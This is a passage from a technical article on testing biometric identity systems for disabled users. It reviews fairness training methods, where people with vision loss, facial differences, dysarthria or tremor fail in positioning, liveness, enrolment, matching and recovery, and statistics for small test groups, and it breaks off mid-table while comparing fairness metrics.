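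Their results do not apply directly to biometrics. Chen and colleagues treat an undeserved favourable decision, such as a loan to someone who will not repay, as a benefit to the group that receives it. Such decisions also became more common for the worse-off group in 61% of combinations. In verification, the equivalent is a false match, so a fairness method that made false matches more common for disabled users would harm them.

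The results for face recognition are mixed. Brown and Russell compared several methods with three matchers on three test sets, grouping people by ethnicity or by ethnicity and gender. They scored each group by how reliably the matcher ranked pairs of photos of the same person above pairs of photos of different people. One established method, fair score normalisation, lowered the worst-served group's score in eight of the nine combinations. The simplest version of their own method, which takes account of where two photos lie in the embedding space, improved every group's score in five of the nine. The method needs no group labels, but it needs representative data from each region of that space, so it may do little for people with facial differences if the data includes no one like them.

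Even when every group's score improves, the overall error rate can rise. With one matcher, another version of Brown and Russell's method raised the worst-served group's ranking score, the area under the ROC curve, from 94.2 to 96.0 without lowering any other group's. At an FMR of 0.1%, however, the overall FNMR rose from 50.4% to 53.4%. In Ahmed and Imtiaz's comparison, too, the worse matcher had the better area under the ROC curve.

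Linghu and colleagues found a similar problem with a training method called MixFairFace. On their main test set, it lowered the FNMR from 25.9% to 22.8% and narrowed the gap between ethnic groups. But on a larger benchmark with a much stricter threshold, it raised the FNMR from 9.1% to 26.6%. They did not publish error rates for each group, so we can't tell which groups gained on the first test or lost on the second.

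Their own method did better. After training on unbalanced data, it reduced inequality in the FMR from 0.82 to 0.66 on one test set and left the FNMR almost unchanged. On their main test set, the published inequality figures for the FMR differ in steps of about 0.06. About 11 false matches divided among four groups would produce that pattern, so one or two false matches could account for many of the differences between methods there.

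### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach is to minimise the highest loss of any group. Under this rule, the bank would choose design B, because its highest group rejection rate is 25% and A's is 40%. Making A worse for the majority would leave its highest rate at 40%, so levelling down would not improve A's result.

Sagawa and Hashimoto found that the obvious version of this, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), fails in large networks. Once a network fits all its training data, every group's training loss is close to zero, so there is no worst group left to improve. They therefore kept the network from fitting all the data by stopping training early or penalising large parameter values more heavily. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task.

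The comparison by Jo and colleagues shows how much such gains lower average accuracy. In the table below, the first task is to tell land birds from water birds despite misleading backgrounds, and the last is to spot toxic comments.

| Task | Standard training: average | Standard training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.3% | 62.6% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
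| Blond hair | 94.9% | 47.7% | 92.6% | 89.3% |
| Toxic comments | 92.1% | 58.6% | 89.9% | 69.0% |

The worst group gained 10 to 42 points, while the average fell by 2 to 5. A team that judged by the average would have rejected all three changes. None of these tasks involves recognising a person.

The gains depend on correct labels. When Jo and colleagues gave 30% of the training examples the wrong label, group DRO's accuracy in the worst group fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on the birds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on hair colour. Mislabelled examples have a high loss, so a method that concentrates on high losses gives them more weight. Their alternative, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set, still reached 85.3% on the birds and 78.2% on hair colour.

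Labelling errors confined to small groups can do even more damage. As the share of wrong labels in the small groups rose from 10% to 60%, the accuracy of a method designed to cope with wrong labels fell from 88.1% to 7.5% in the worst group of birds. The reference-set method held at 78.3%. A biometric log would contain such errors if fraud filters had marked slow but genuine users as attackers. However, the reference set must include the neglected group, and Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when it does not.

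The people who use a system may also differ from those in its training data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the small groups between training and testing. One leading method, which had done well on the original hair-colour data, lost about 35% of its worst-group accuracy. By analogy, a system trained on people with Bell's palsy might work much less well for people whose facial paralysis follows a stroke, even if the developer had given both groups the same label.

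### Training without group labels

Developers often don't know who is disabled, so a method that needs no group labels is attractive. Hashimoto and colleagues assume only that every group makes up at least a share α of the population. They consider every reweighting of the data within a set chi-squared divergence of the original mix, and minimise the highest average loss among them. If the maximum divergence is at least (1/α − 1)², this worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss of any group, so reducing it limits every group's loss. The required divergence is 16 for α = 20% and 2,401 for α = 2%, so protecting very small groups means guarding against extreme reweightings.

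In practice the program picks a cut-off η and minimises the average of (loss − η)², counting only examples whose loss is above η. With a cut-off of 1, an example with a loss of 3 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 2, and an example with a loss of 0.5 doesn't count.

In the two-group simulation, this method kept the shrinking group's accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues also tried it on text prediction, with 1,000 crowd workers. They trained models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in different proportions. With a model's help, each worker retyped ten tweets written in one of the two varieties, then rated the experience and said whether they would keep using such a system.

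The researchers fed the answers into their update rule. In the simulation, satisfaction among the African-American English group was 4.0 out of 5, up from 3.7 under standard training, and the share who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the other group. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the workers copied tweets they had been assigned and only said whether they would stay.

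Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their method conflicts with the classical practice of discarding outliers, because noisy or malicious data can look just like data from a neglected minority. They also consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. A biometric developer would face the first problem, because a photo filed under the wrong name and a photo of a face with unusual movement can both have a high loss. Discarding both removes the disabled user's photo from the training data, but giving both more weight trains the matcher to treat two different people as one.

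Unlike bird photos, biometric data often include several samples from the same person, which can help distinguish a misfiled photo from an unusual but genuine one. A misfiled photo will usually differ from the others under that name, whereas a woman whose left eyelid does not close will look much the same in all of her photos. This check is less reliable for someone whose tremor changes during the day, because their genuine samples may also differ from one another.

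## Where disabled users fail, stage by stage

No tester can recruit people with every impairment, but many impairments cause trouble mainly at one or two stages, which helps testers choose whom to recruit. The evidence about each stage varies in quality. Some is measurement, in which researchers watched people use a system and counted the failures. Some is self-report from users, who usually don't know which stage rejected them. The rest is hypothesis, based on comparing what a system requires with what a person with a given impairment can do.

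| Stage | People to include in the test | Evidence that they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | People who are blind or have low vision, a tremor or limited arm movement | Measurement for vision loss, in a small group; hypothesis for the others |
| Capture | People who cannot see what the camera sees; people who wear dressings, breathing masks or dark glasses | Self-report |
| Liveness | People who cannot blink, smile, turn their head or speak clearly on request | Self-report and hypothesis for faces; measurement for spoken words |
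| Enrolment | People with physical impairments, eye conditions or learning disabilities | Measurement from 2005, mostly for disabled people as one group |
| Matching | People whose face, voice or walk has changed since enrolment | Measurement for some voice conditions; self-report for faces |
| Time limits | Screen-reader users; people who move, speak or read slowly | Measurement of times; self-report of lockouts |
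| Recovery | People who cannot use the fallback method either | Self-report |

### Positioning

To scan a face, an eye or a palm with a phone, users have to hold the phone in the right place relative to their body. In *Usability of Biometric Authentication Methods for Citizens with Disabilities*, ten Brink and Scollan (2019) call this dynamic device positioning. They worked at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and recruited 30 people: ten who were blind or had low vision, ten with hearing loss and ten with no disability. The participants logged in to a prototype phone app with a PIN, a fingerprint, an eye scan and a palm scan, normally twice with each method they had managed to enrol in.

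| Method | No disability | Hearing loss | Vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN | 18 of 18 attempts | 22 of 22 | 14 of 14 |
| Fingerprint | 18 of 18 | 22 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Eye | 17 of 18 (94%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Palm | 9 of 12 (75%) | 12 of 17 (71%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

Everyone succeeded with the PIN and the fingerprint sensor, which has an edge that users can feel. Participants with vision loss failed 6 of their 14 attempts with the eye scan, and those with no disability failed 1 of 18. Across all four methods, the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The differences between methods were not significant, which is unsurprising because only five to seven people with vision loss used each camera method.

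The table probably understates the problem, because it leaves out people who could not enrol. Several participants with vision loss never managed to enrol a palm. Some needed spoken or physical help from the researchers to use the eye and palm scans.

Hearing loss made little difference, but none of the four methods relied on sound. Ten Brink and Scollan therefore recommend testing each method with people whose disabilities affect the abilities it requires. A system that gives spoken instructions needs testers with hearing loss, and one that shows an oval on the screen needs testers who cannot see it.

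Better guidance may solve much of the positioning problem. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) interviewed blind and low-vision people in the United States about proving their identity to government services, and analysed 219 Reddit posts. One participant, a totally blind man over 65, compared two face-scanning systems. Apple's Face ID guided him into position with sounds and vibrations, and he could use it alone. ID.me, which checks identities for government agencies, relied on visual cues, and he needed a sighted person's help.

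This is one man's account of two products with different purposes. Face ID compares a phone's owner with a record made on the same phone, and the owner gets practice many times a day. An ID.me user may go through the check only once. Practice could explain part of the contrast. Several people with vision loss told ten Brink and Scollan that Face ID had been difficult at first but that they now used it regularly and were very satisfied. A tester could separate the effect of practice from that of sounds and vibrations by having the same blind volunteers use one face system over several sessions, with the sounds and vibrations turned on or off in random order.

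The interviews are better evidence of how people fail than of how many do, because the reported numbers are inconsistent. Oommen and Sharma report 16 interviewees in some places and 13 in others. One of their tables counts login failures for all 13, while another lists two people who reported no challenges.

Tremor, a weak grip and limited arm movement should also make positioning harder, since the user has to hold the phone still at a set distance, but neither study tested this.

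### Capture

Remote identity checks often require a photograph of a document as well as a selfie. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants lost access to her US Social Security account because every photograph she took of her identity card failed an automated quality check. She got no explanation that her screen reader could read aloud, and the site offered no other way to regain access. The man who compared Face ID with ID.me worked around the same problem by lining up the camera as well as he could, then running the picture through text-recognition software to check that he had photographed the correct side. An identity check can therefore shut out a blind person before their face is checked, and a test that supplies ready-made document images would not detect this failure.

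Things people wear for medical reasons can also spoil a capture. In *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, a 2024 survey by the campaign group Face Equality International, one respondent who wore sunglasses because of an eye condition found that face unlock sometimes failed. Another covered part of their face with gauze and skin-coloured tape, which video-meeting software did not treat as part of the face.

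The survey drew 60 usable responses, six of them partial, mostly from the UK and the US. Respondents' conditions included burns, birthmarks, facial paralysis, craniofacial conditions and reconstruction after cancer. Of those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never, and 27% said they always worked. For bank apps and similar secure apps, the figures were 47% and 21%.

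These percentages summarise survey answers and are not error rates. The group advertised the survey on social media and through partner organisations, so people who had trouble were probably more likely to answer. The survey had no comparison group, and e-gates also turn away travellers without facial differences. The answers are vague too, since two people whose gate fails on one trip in four might choose "usually" and "sometimes". Even in a random sample of 60, the margin of error on 58% would be about 12 percentage points, and not all 60 respondents had used an e-gate. Face Equality International does not claim that the results are representative.

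The survey is more useful for deciding whom to recruit. People who rated their facial difference as barely noticeable also reported failures, so a tester who recruits only people with obvious differences could miss some users at risk.

### Liveness

Several respondents described rejections that look like failed liveness checks. One could not open a bank account because the app "would not approve that I was human". Another lost time on a job offer because two identity apps did not accept their face as real. A third, who has one eye partly closed by swelling, had trouble with e-gates and photo booths that told them to open their eyes.

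Fifty-eight percent of respondents said their condition affected how their face moves or shows emotion. Bad experiences seemed more common in this group. Face Equality International suggests that the liveness check may require a movement the person cannot make, or that the matcher may be less reliable at linking pictures of a face that moves differently. The survey is too small to establish the pattern, let alone its cause.

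A tester with access to the system's logs can tell which explanation is right. The liveness check or the camera is at fault if people with facial paralysis fail before the matcher produces a score, and matching is at fault if they get a low score. The tester should also run the check with any accessibility settings on and off. Che reports that Apple lets owners turn off Face ID's requirement to look at the screen with open eyes, and that the Supreme Court of India ordered alternatives to blink-based checks in 2025.

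Genuine users can also fail liveness checks that ask for no movement. The UK Home Office's *Biometric self-enrolment feasibility trials* (2022) describes a test in which 545 people enrolled their own faces and fingerprints with phone apps and self-service kiosks. The kiosks' most common error in detecting face attacks was to flag a genuine participant as an attack, often because of hair or something the person was wearing other than glasses. This result is for the general public. Breathing masks, dressings and head supports would plausibly cause the same error, but this remains a hypothesis.

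Like a face system that asks users to blink, a voice system can guard against recordings by asking callers to repeat a phrase it has just chosen. It must then recognise the words as well as the speaker. The *EasyCall corpus* (2021) is a set of spoken commands recorded by healthy speakers and people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech. One commercial speech recogniser had a word error rate of 6.55% for the healthy speakers and 61.9% for those with dysarthria. For a second product, the rates were 27% and 135%. A word error rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words in the transcript that nobody spoke.

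Recognisers have changed since 2021, so these numbers are weak evidence about current products. They are still a reason for testers to log "wrong phrase" separately from "wrong voice", because a caller with dysarthria may fail the phrase check every time and never reach the voice check.

### Enrolment

The main measurements of enrolment come from a British trial whose results were published in 2005, when the government was planning national identity cards. According to the financial news site Finextra, the UK Passport Service, the Home Office and the driver licensing agency commissioned the trial, and the contractor Atos Origin ran it. More than 10,000 people took part. The detailed analysis covered 750 disabled people and a quota sample of 2,000 people chosen to match the general population. Each volunteer tried to enrol their face, both irises and fingerprints, then to verify their identity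 against the new records.

The enrolment figures below come from Privacy International's *UK Identity Cards and Social Exclusion* (2005), a report by a group that opposed the cards.

| Biometric | Failed to enrol: disabled | Failed to enrol: others | Verified: disabled | Verified: quota sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 2% | Not given | 48% | 69% |
| Iris | 39% | 9–12% | 91% | 96% |
| Fingerprint | 3.9% | 0.7% | 80% | 81% |

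Over enrolment and verification together, fingerprints served the disabled volunteers best. The iris scan looks best on the verification figures alone, with a gap of only five points between disabled people and the quota sample, but those figures leave out everyone who failed to enrol. If 61% of disabled volunteers enrolled an iris and 91% of those verified, then only about 56% got through both stages (0.61 × 0.91). The share for other people was 84–87%, a gap of about 30 points. The same calculation for fingerprints gives about 77% of disabled volunteers and 80% of others.

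The 39% figure should be treated with some caution. Privacy International describes these people as unable to register an iris, whereas Finextra says only that they "experienced problems with enrolment". Age could also explain part of the gap if the disabled volunteers were older than the quota sample, since volunteers aged 60 or over failed iris enrolment 22% of the time. Neither account gives the disabled volunteers' ages.

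The figures also treat 750 people with very different impairments as one group. Privacy International breaks down the results by impairment only for fingerprints, where enrolment failed most often for people with physical impairments and people with learning disabilities. These two groups could well fail for different reasons. A person with a stiff hand may be unable to lay a finger flat, while a person with a learning disability may not follow the instructions. If so, the first person needs a better sensor and the second needs clearer prompts, and a tester who merges the two groups cannot tell which change to make.

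Everyone in the quota sample enrolled on at least one biometric, but 0.62% of the disabled volunteers, about five people, could not enrol on any of the three. Privacy International applied that rate to the UK's roughly 10 million disabled people and concluded that about 62,000 could not enrol at all. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 20,000 to 150,000 even if the volunteers had been a random sample.

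Potter (2005), in *Biometric trial results*, explains that the trial was meant to test the enrolment process and record how people experienced it, not to compare the technologies' accuracy. Some of the failures were unrelated to disability. Lighting affected face verification, the fingerprint scanner was sometimes too small for large fingers, and the face system failed to recognise one woman who had tucked her hair behind her ears a few minutes after enrolling.

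Face recognition has improved greatly since 2005, when 31% of the quota sample failed a one-to-one check. In the Home Office's 2021 test, software did a harder task: it searched a gallery of 2.7 million images for each participant's passport photo. With pictures from the best kiosk, it failed to find the photo only 1% of the time. For all five kiosk suppliers, more than 90% of participants completed the process, typically in about two minutes.

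The physical demands have changed less. People still had to place their fingers on the kiosks' glass, and fingerprint capture succeeded less often with older participants. The Home Office also asked participants about disabilities, missing fingers and damaged skin, so it may have the data to show how these affected the results. But the completion rates above are averages over everyone, so they cannot show whether the 2005 gap has closed. The old trial is therefore a good reason to measure enrolment separately for each impairment, but its results don't reliably predict how a current product will perform.

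### Matching

Most measurements of matching accuracy by impairment come from voice systems. Researchers usually report the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal. *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues, 2022) compared German patients with healthy speakers.

| Speakers | EER | EER of healthy speakers | Same headset model? |
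|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with dysarthria | 2.91% | 3.12% | Yes |
| Adults with voice disorders (dysphonia) | 2.40% | 3.12% | No |
| Children with cleft lip and palate, first group | 7.82% | 5.72% | Yes |
| Children with cleft lip and palate, second group | 5.25% | 5.72% | No |

The difference for dysarthria was not statistically significant. Children with cleft lip and palate did significantly worse than healthy children when both groups used the same headset, but not when they used different ones. The two cleft groups differed by 2.6 points, more than the 2.1 points between the healthy children and the cleft group that used the same headset. The microphone can evidently matter as much as the condition, so a tester should record all groups on the same equipment.

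The results are encouraging for people with dysarthria, because their voices remain distinctive enough to tell apart. The patients' intelligibility did not matter either, since the correlation between a speaker group's error rate and the share of its words that a speech recogniser identified correctly was close to zero in the larger experiments. A caller who fails a spoken-phrase check may therefore still have a voice that the system could match.

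But the study does not show how such a caller would fare with an ordinary bank's system. The researchers trained a separate system for each group on 68 adults from that group and tested it on 17 others, repeating this 20 times with different samples. A bank would use one system for everyone, trained mostly on typical speech. The researchers say they adjusted the adult comparison for age, but their 85 healthy adults averaged 24, while the patients with dysarthria from whom they drew their sample averaged 63.

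The EER can also hide a difference between groups, because each group's rate applies at a different threshold. Suppose the EER is 3% both for typical speakers, at a threshold of 70, and for speakers with dysarthria, at a threshold of 60. A bank that sets its threshold at 70 for everyone will reject 3% of typical speakers and more than 3% of those with dysarthria, perhaps many more. In *InterBias-SV*, a benchmark for matching voices, Kamel, Dutta and colleagues (2026) likewise decline to treat EERs by group as a test of fairness at a shared threshold.

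A change in the voice since enrolment may cause more trouble than an unusual voice that stays the same. Kamel and colleagues tested this with recordings of emotional speech. The average EER was 8.3% when the stored and test recordings were both neutral, 19.1% when both were fearful, and 25.6% when fearful speech was compared with a stored neutral recording. The mismatch therefore seems to have added about 6.5 percentage points to the effect of fear itself, although the numbers of matched and mismatched comparisons differed.

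Illness can change a voice for much longer than fear does. *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment* (2023) followed people with oral cancer through surgery and radiotherapy. The system confused patients with one another at almost the same rate throughout, but their voices grew less like their own earlier recordings. A patient who enrolled before surgery could therefore find it harder to log in afterwards, even though an impostor would find it no easier. In *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a review of more than 400 studies, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) also warn that when age or health changes a voice, false rejections can lock people out of financial accounts.

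A tester can measure this effect directly. *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification* (2024) compares results for pairs of recordings made on different dates with results for pairs made on the same date. The same design would work for faces, and for a tremor that varies during the day.

For faces, the evidence on how physical changes affect recognition comes from users' own reports. Respondents to the Face Equality International survey said that phone unlocking failed at certain stages of healing, or worked intermittently because their condition flares up. One tried to travel only when their passport was fairly new, because their face was changing. Phone unlocking worked usually or always for 62% of those who had tried it, a better result than for e-gates. This may be because recent records are easier to match, as a phone's owner can enrol their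 current face at any time, while a passport photo may be years old. But respondents also used the two systems in different light and under different pressure, which could also explain the difference.

Neither the survey nor these accounts of the UK trial give separate rejection rates for facial paralysis, craniofacial conditions, dementia, eye disease or missing fingers. Hypotheses about several of these are still specific enough to test. An eye disease or operation that changes the look of the iris or the shape of the pupil could lower a person's match score against an earlier scan, and involuntary eye movement could blur the new scan. Manual work or a skin condition can wear down fingerprint ridges, so testers should look for both failed captures and low scores.

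Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk. A person who enrols while walking unaided and later uses a cane has changed what the system measures, and a wheelchair user may have no gait to measure. BSI's *Information technology biometrics guide on designing accessible and inclusive biometric systems* lists finger, face, iris, signature, blood-vessel, hand-shape and voice recognition, but not gait. A tester would need to compare walks with and without the aid, and count people who cannot walk as failures to acquire.

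False matches between people with the same condition need a separate test, because none of these measurements taken at a threshold set for one group shows how often such matches would happen in actual use.

### Time limits

A user can do everything right and still fail by taking too long. In ten Brink and Scollan's study, participants with vision loss took 16 seconds on average to enter a PIN, often because they had to listen to a screen reader go through the digits. Those with no disability took 9 seconds. The longest successful login by someone with vision loss took 57 seconds with the eye scan and 81 with the palm. Both would have failed under a 30-second limit. In the UK trial, enrolment took an average of 9 minutes 43 seconds for disabled volunteers and 7 minutes 56 seconds for the quota sample.

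These averages hide the slowest people, who are the only ones a time limit affects. A tester who wants to set a limit should therefore look at the longest times in each group and, during the test, let people continue until they finish or give up. If the test already has a limit, the slowest users are recorded only as failures, and nobody can tell whether another ten seconds would have been enough.

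Oommen and Sharma found that a login can fail outside the biometric step. One participant had to leave the login page to find a one-time code in her email. By the time she returned, the page had reset and sent a new code, and the cycle repeated. Voice systems have a less visible limit, which is the length of silence after which the software treats the speaker as finished. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who pauses mid-sentence for cognitive reasons gets cut off, even if the system would have recognised their speech correctly. People with dementia may be at risk from these cut-offs and from any check with several steps in a fixed order, although this is a hypothesis.

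### Recovery after failure

The harm from a rejection depends on what the user can do next. One respondent to the Face Equality International survey was locked out of a bank account, and the bank had to contact its head office to switch off face recognition. Another could not register with an online health service because the software failed to match their face to their identity photo. They could not find a person to help, sent in a support request and gave up.

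A second biometric is a less reliable fallback than it seems, because people who fail the first may also fail the second. One respondent had given up on face recognition for banking and could not use fingerprints either. The UK trial gives a rough measure of this overlap. If failures to enrol a face, an iris and a fingerprint had been independent, about 0.03% of disabled volunteers would have failed all three (0.02 × 0.39 × 0.039). In fact 0.62% did, some 20 times as many. That is only about five people, but fewer than one would have been expected if the failures were independent. Testers should therefore try both the main method and the fallback on the same volunteers, because testing each on different people cannot reveal the overlap.

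Non-biometric fallbacks can fail too. A blind participant in Oommen and Sharma's study went to a Social Security office and found a touchscreen with no raised buttons or braille. She had to bring a friend to operate it and say her Social Security number aloud in a public room, though a log would record her visit as a successful identification.

In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government what it had done to assess the barriers that facial checks pose for ventilator users. The government replied that the official rules let identity services offer methods that do not use the face, and that businesses can choose to accept them (Parallel Parliament, *Biometrics*, 2026). It gave no figures for how many ventilator users fail the checks or how many find another way to prove their identity.

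To get such a figure, a tester has to keep observing after the first rejection and record whether each person gets in, how long it takes, whether they need help and what private information they have to reveal. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants had managed an identity check alone by video call, with a trained agent telling them where to hold each document, but they had come across that option only once.

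## Testing group by group with small numbers of people

A tester who knows where people may fail still has to decide who belongs in which group, how many people to recruit and what their results can prove. The tester must first choose the groups, then recruit people for each, record every failed attempt, and finally report each group's rates with a margin of error. Mistakes in choosing the groups are the hardest to fix, because the tester cannot later separate people recorded under the same label.

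### Function or diagnosis

A tester can group people by diagnosis, such as Bell's palsy or Parkinson's disease, or by what they can do, such as blink on request, hold a phone still or speak steadily.

A person's functional limitation is usually closer to the cause of the failure than their medical condition is. Grouping people by function also makes recruitment easier, because a tester can recruit 30 people who cannot close both eyes instead of 30 with each condition that causes this. Developers can also see from the result what to change.

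But grouping by function works only if the tester has guessed the right function. A tester who sorts volunteers by whether they can blink may not notice that the matcher gives low scores to people who have had facial surgery. Grouping by diagnosis can reveal effects that nobody predicted, including false matches between people who look alike because they share a genetic condition. A diagnosis also helps predict how a person's condition will change, since Parkinson's disease gets worse over time while most people with Bell's palsy recover. Testers will often find volunteers by diagnosis anyway, because that is how clinics and patient organisations know their members.

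A tester can combine the two approaches by recruiting volunteers by diagnosis, giving each a few short physical tasks on the day, and analysing the results both by diagnosis and by what each person could do. The tasks must be separate from the product, because if "cannot blink" means "failed the app's blink check", that group will have a failure rate of 100% by definition.

ISO/IEC 19795-10, the standard for comparing biometric performance across groups, has a similar rule that testers should not infer a person's group from the biometric sample itself (ISO, 2024). In one of the standard's examples, the tester measures the width of the eye opening from the same photo that the matcher uses, so lens distortion can affect both the grouping and the match. For the blink test, an observer should therefore ask each volunteer to close both eyes, then write down what happens.

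Many abilities vary by degree. The observer could record how many millimetres the eyelids stay apart instead of a yes or no, and the tester could then see whether failures rise steadily with the gap or jump at a certain width.

### The pooling error

Suppose 2,000 disabled people use a face login. Of these, 200 cannot close both eyes on request and fail 90% of the time, while the other 1,800 fail 2% of the time. The small group has 180 failures and the large one has 36, so the pooled failure rate is 216 out of 2,000, or 10.8%.

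This rate is more than five times the true rate for the 1,800 and less than an eighth of the true rate for the 200. Even though the tester reported disabled people separately, it hides the smaller group just as an average over all users would. It also looks reliable, because with 2,000 people the margin of error is only about 1.4 percentage points.

The pooled rate also depends on who happens to volunteer. If people who cannot close both eyes make up 20% of another laboratory's disabled volunteers instead of 10%, that laboratory will report 19.6% for the same product. A buyer could easily conclude that the product had got worse.

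### Recruiting people and recording failures

Most functional groups are so small that a random test crew will include few or none of their members, so the tester has to recruit them deliberately. This distorts the overall rate but not each group's own rate, and the tester can correct the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of real users.

The tester should log every attempt, including those that end before the matcher produces a score. Each entry needs a code for the person, the stage at which the attempt ended, the reason the software gave, the time taken and any help from staff. Giving up counts as a failure. The tester should also count people who cannot enrol, and should not replace them with volunteers who can.

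### What thirty people can show

Suppose a tester recruits 30 people with a hand tremor and all of them get in. If each person's true chance of failure were p, the chance of all 30 getting in would be (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5% when p is 9.5%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 10% with 95% confidence, but it does not rule out a rate of 8%. When n people are tested and none fail, the upper limit at this confidence level is approximately 3/n.

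| People tested | Upper limit if nobody fails | Upper limit if one person fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

To show that a group's failure rate is below 1%, the tester must test 299 people with no failures. If one person fails, the number needed rises to about 473. Few testers will find that many people who cannot close both eyes. These numbers also assume that the volunteers are a random sample of the group, but people who join through a patient organisation may be more confident with technology than others in the group.

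Small tests can show that a system is bad much more reliably than they can show that it is good. Suppose the tester decides in advance to investigate if the system fails for two or more of 30 people. A system with a true failure rate of 1% will trigger an investigation less than 4% of the time, while one with a rate of 10% will do so 82% of the time. A system with a rate of 40% will practically always trigger one.

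The next table gives invented results for three groups. Each person counts once, and counts as a failure if they could not enrol or did not get in within the permitted tries.

| Group | People | Failed | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot close both eyes | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Hand tremor | 30 | 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| Neither | 300 | 3 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

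Even with 20 people, the first result clearly shows that the system fails most of the group. The tremor result is less clear, and its interval slightly overlaps the one for people with neither impairment. But if the two rates were equal, three or more of the six failures would fall in the tremor group by chance only about 1% of the time. The tester therefore has good evidence of a gap but an imprecise estimate of its size, and should recruit more people with tremor before deciding how serious it is.

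### Why ten attempts are not ten people

Asking each person to try again does little to make up for a small group. If a woman cannot blink at the first prompt, her next nine attempts add almost nothing to what the tester knows about other people. Thirty people making ten attempts each are therefore weaker evidence of an error rate below 1% than 300 people making one attempt each.

A standard approximation gives the number of independent attempts that the data are worth:

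effective attempts = people × attempts each / (1 + (attempts each − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ measures how alike one person's attempts are. It is 0 if failing once does not help predict the result of the next try, and 1 if each person either always fails or always succeeds. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 attempts give as much information as about 107 independent attempts. With ρ = 1, they give as much as 30, the number of people.

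Treating repeated attempts by the same person as independent makes results look far too precise. If 30 people each make ten attempts, and one person fails all ten while nobody else fails, the failure rate is 3.3% whether we count attempts or people. But the confidence interval is about 1.6% to 6% if we treat the 300 attempts as independent, and 0.1% to 17% if we count people.

A good way to handle repeated attempts is to resample people rather than attempts, as *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) does. The program draws a new sample at random from the original volunteers, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and keeps each person's attempts together. It then recalculates every group's false non-match rate (FNMR) and records the largest change in any group. After thousands of repetitions, these changes show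 how far a group's rate might differ from the overall rate by chance.

Using the largest change also guards against false positives from checking many groups. If there are no real gaps and the checks are independent, a tester who checks 20 groups separately at the 95% level still has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap.

The resulting margin is wide. In simulations with an overall FNMR of 2.5%, ten attempts per person and ρ = 0.2, Schuckers and colleagues found that 400 people divided among six groups gave a margin of about 3.5 percentage points, so a group's rate would have to exceed about 6% to stand out. With 1,200 people, the margin was 1.8 points. When groups were compared by ratio instead, the margin with 400 people was a factor of more than 500, because some groups had few errors or none. With 1,200 people, it was a factor of 2.8.

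If nobody in a group fails, nobody in any resampled group will fail either, so resampling will show no uncertainty. The tester then has to use the (1 − p)ⁿ calculation. False match rates need extra care because the same person appears in many comparisons. Thirty people form 435 pairs, and each person is in 29 of them. Conti and Clémençon write in *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* that simple resampling is not valid for these rates and that testers must recentre the results.

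### Three scores that disagree

A buyer comparing products may want one number for how evenly each performs across groups. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and three are common in face recognition. All three combine differences between groups in the false match rate (FMR) with differences in the FNMR, using a weight α between 0 and 1 to set how much the false matches count.

The Fairness Discrepancy Rate (FDR) comes from de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*. It subtracts the largest gaps between any two groups from 1:

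FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

Scientists at NIST, the US standards institute, proposed the Inequity Rate (IR), which divides instead of subtracting:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)^α × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)^(1 − α)

Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested both on published error rates for 126 algorithms and added a third, the Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability (GARBE). It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

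GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

G(x) = n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean of x)

The sum runs over every pair of the n groups. With three groups, G is the highest rate minus the lowest, divided by the sum of all three rates.

The table below shows the scores, with α = 0.5, for four invented systems. The rates are listed in order for people with no impairment, limited facial movement and tremor.

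| System | FNMR | FMR | FDR (fairest = 1) | IR (fairest = 1) | GARBE (fairest = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 1%, 3% | 0.01% for all | 0.9900 | **1.73** | 0.20 |
| B | 1%, 4%, 4% | 0.01% for all | 0.9850 | 2.00 | **0.17** |
| C | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.01% for all | **0.9975** | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.6% | 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.11% | 0.9970 | 8.12 | 0.70 |

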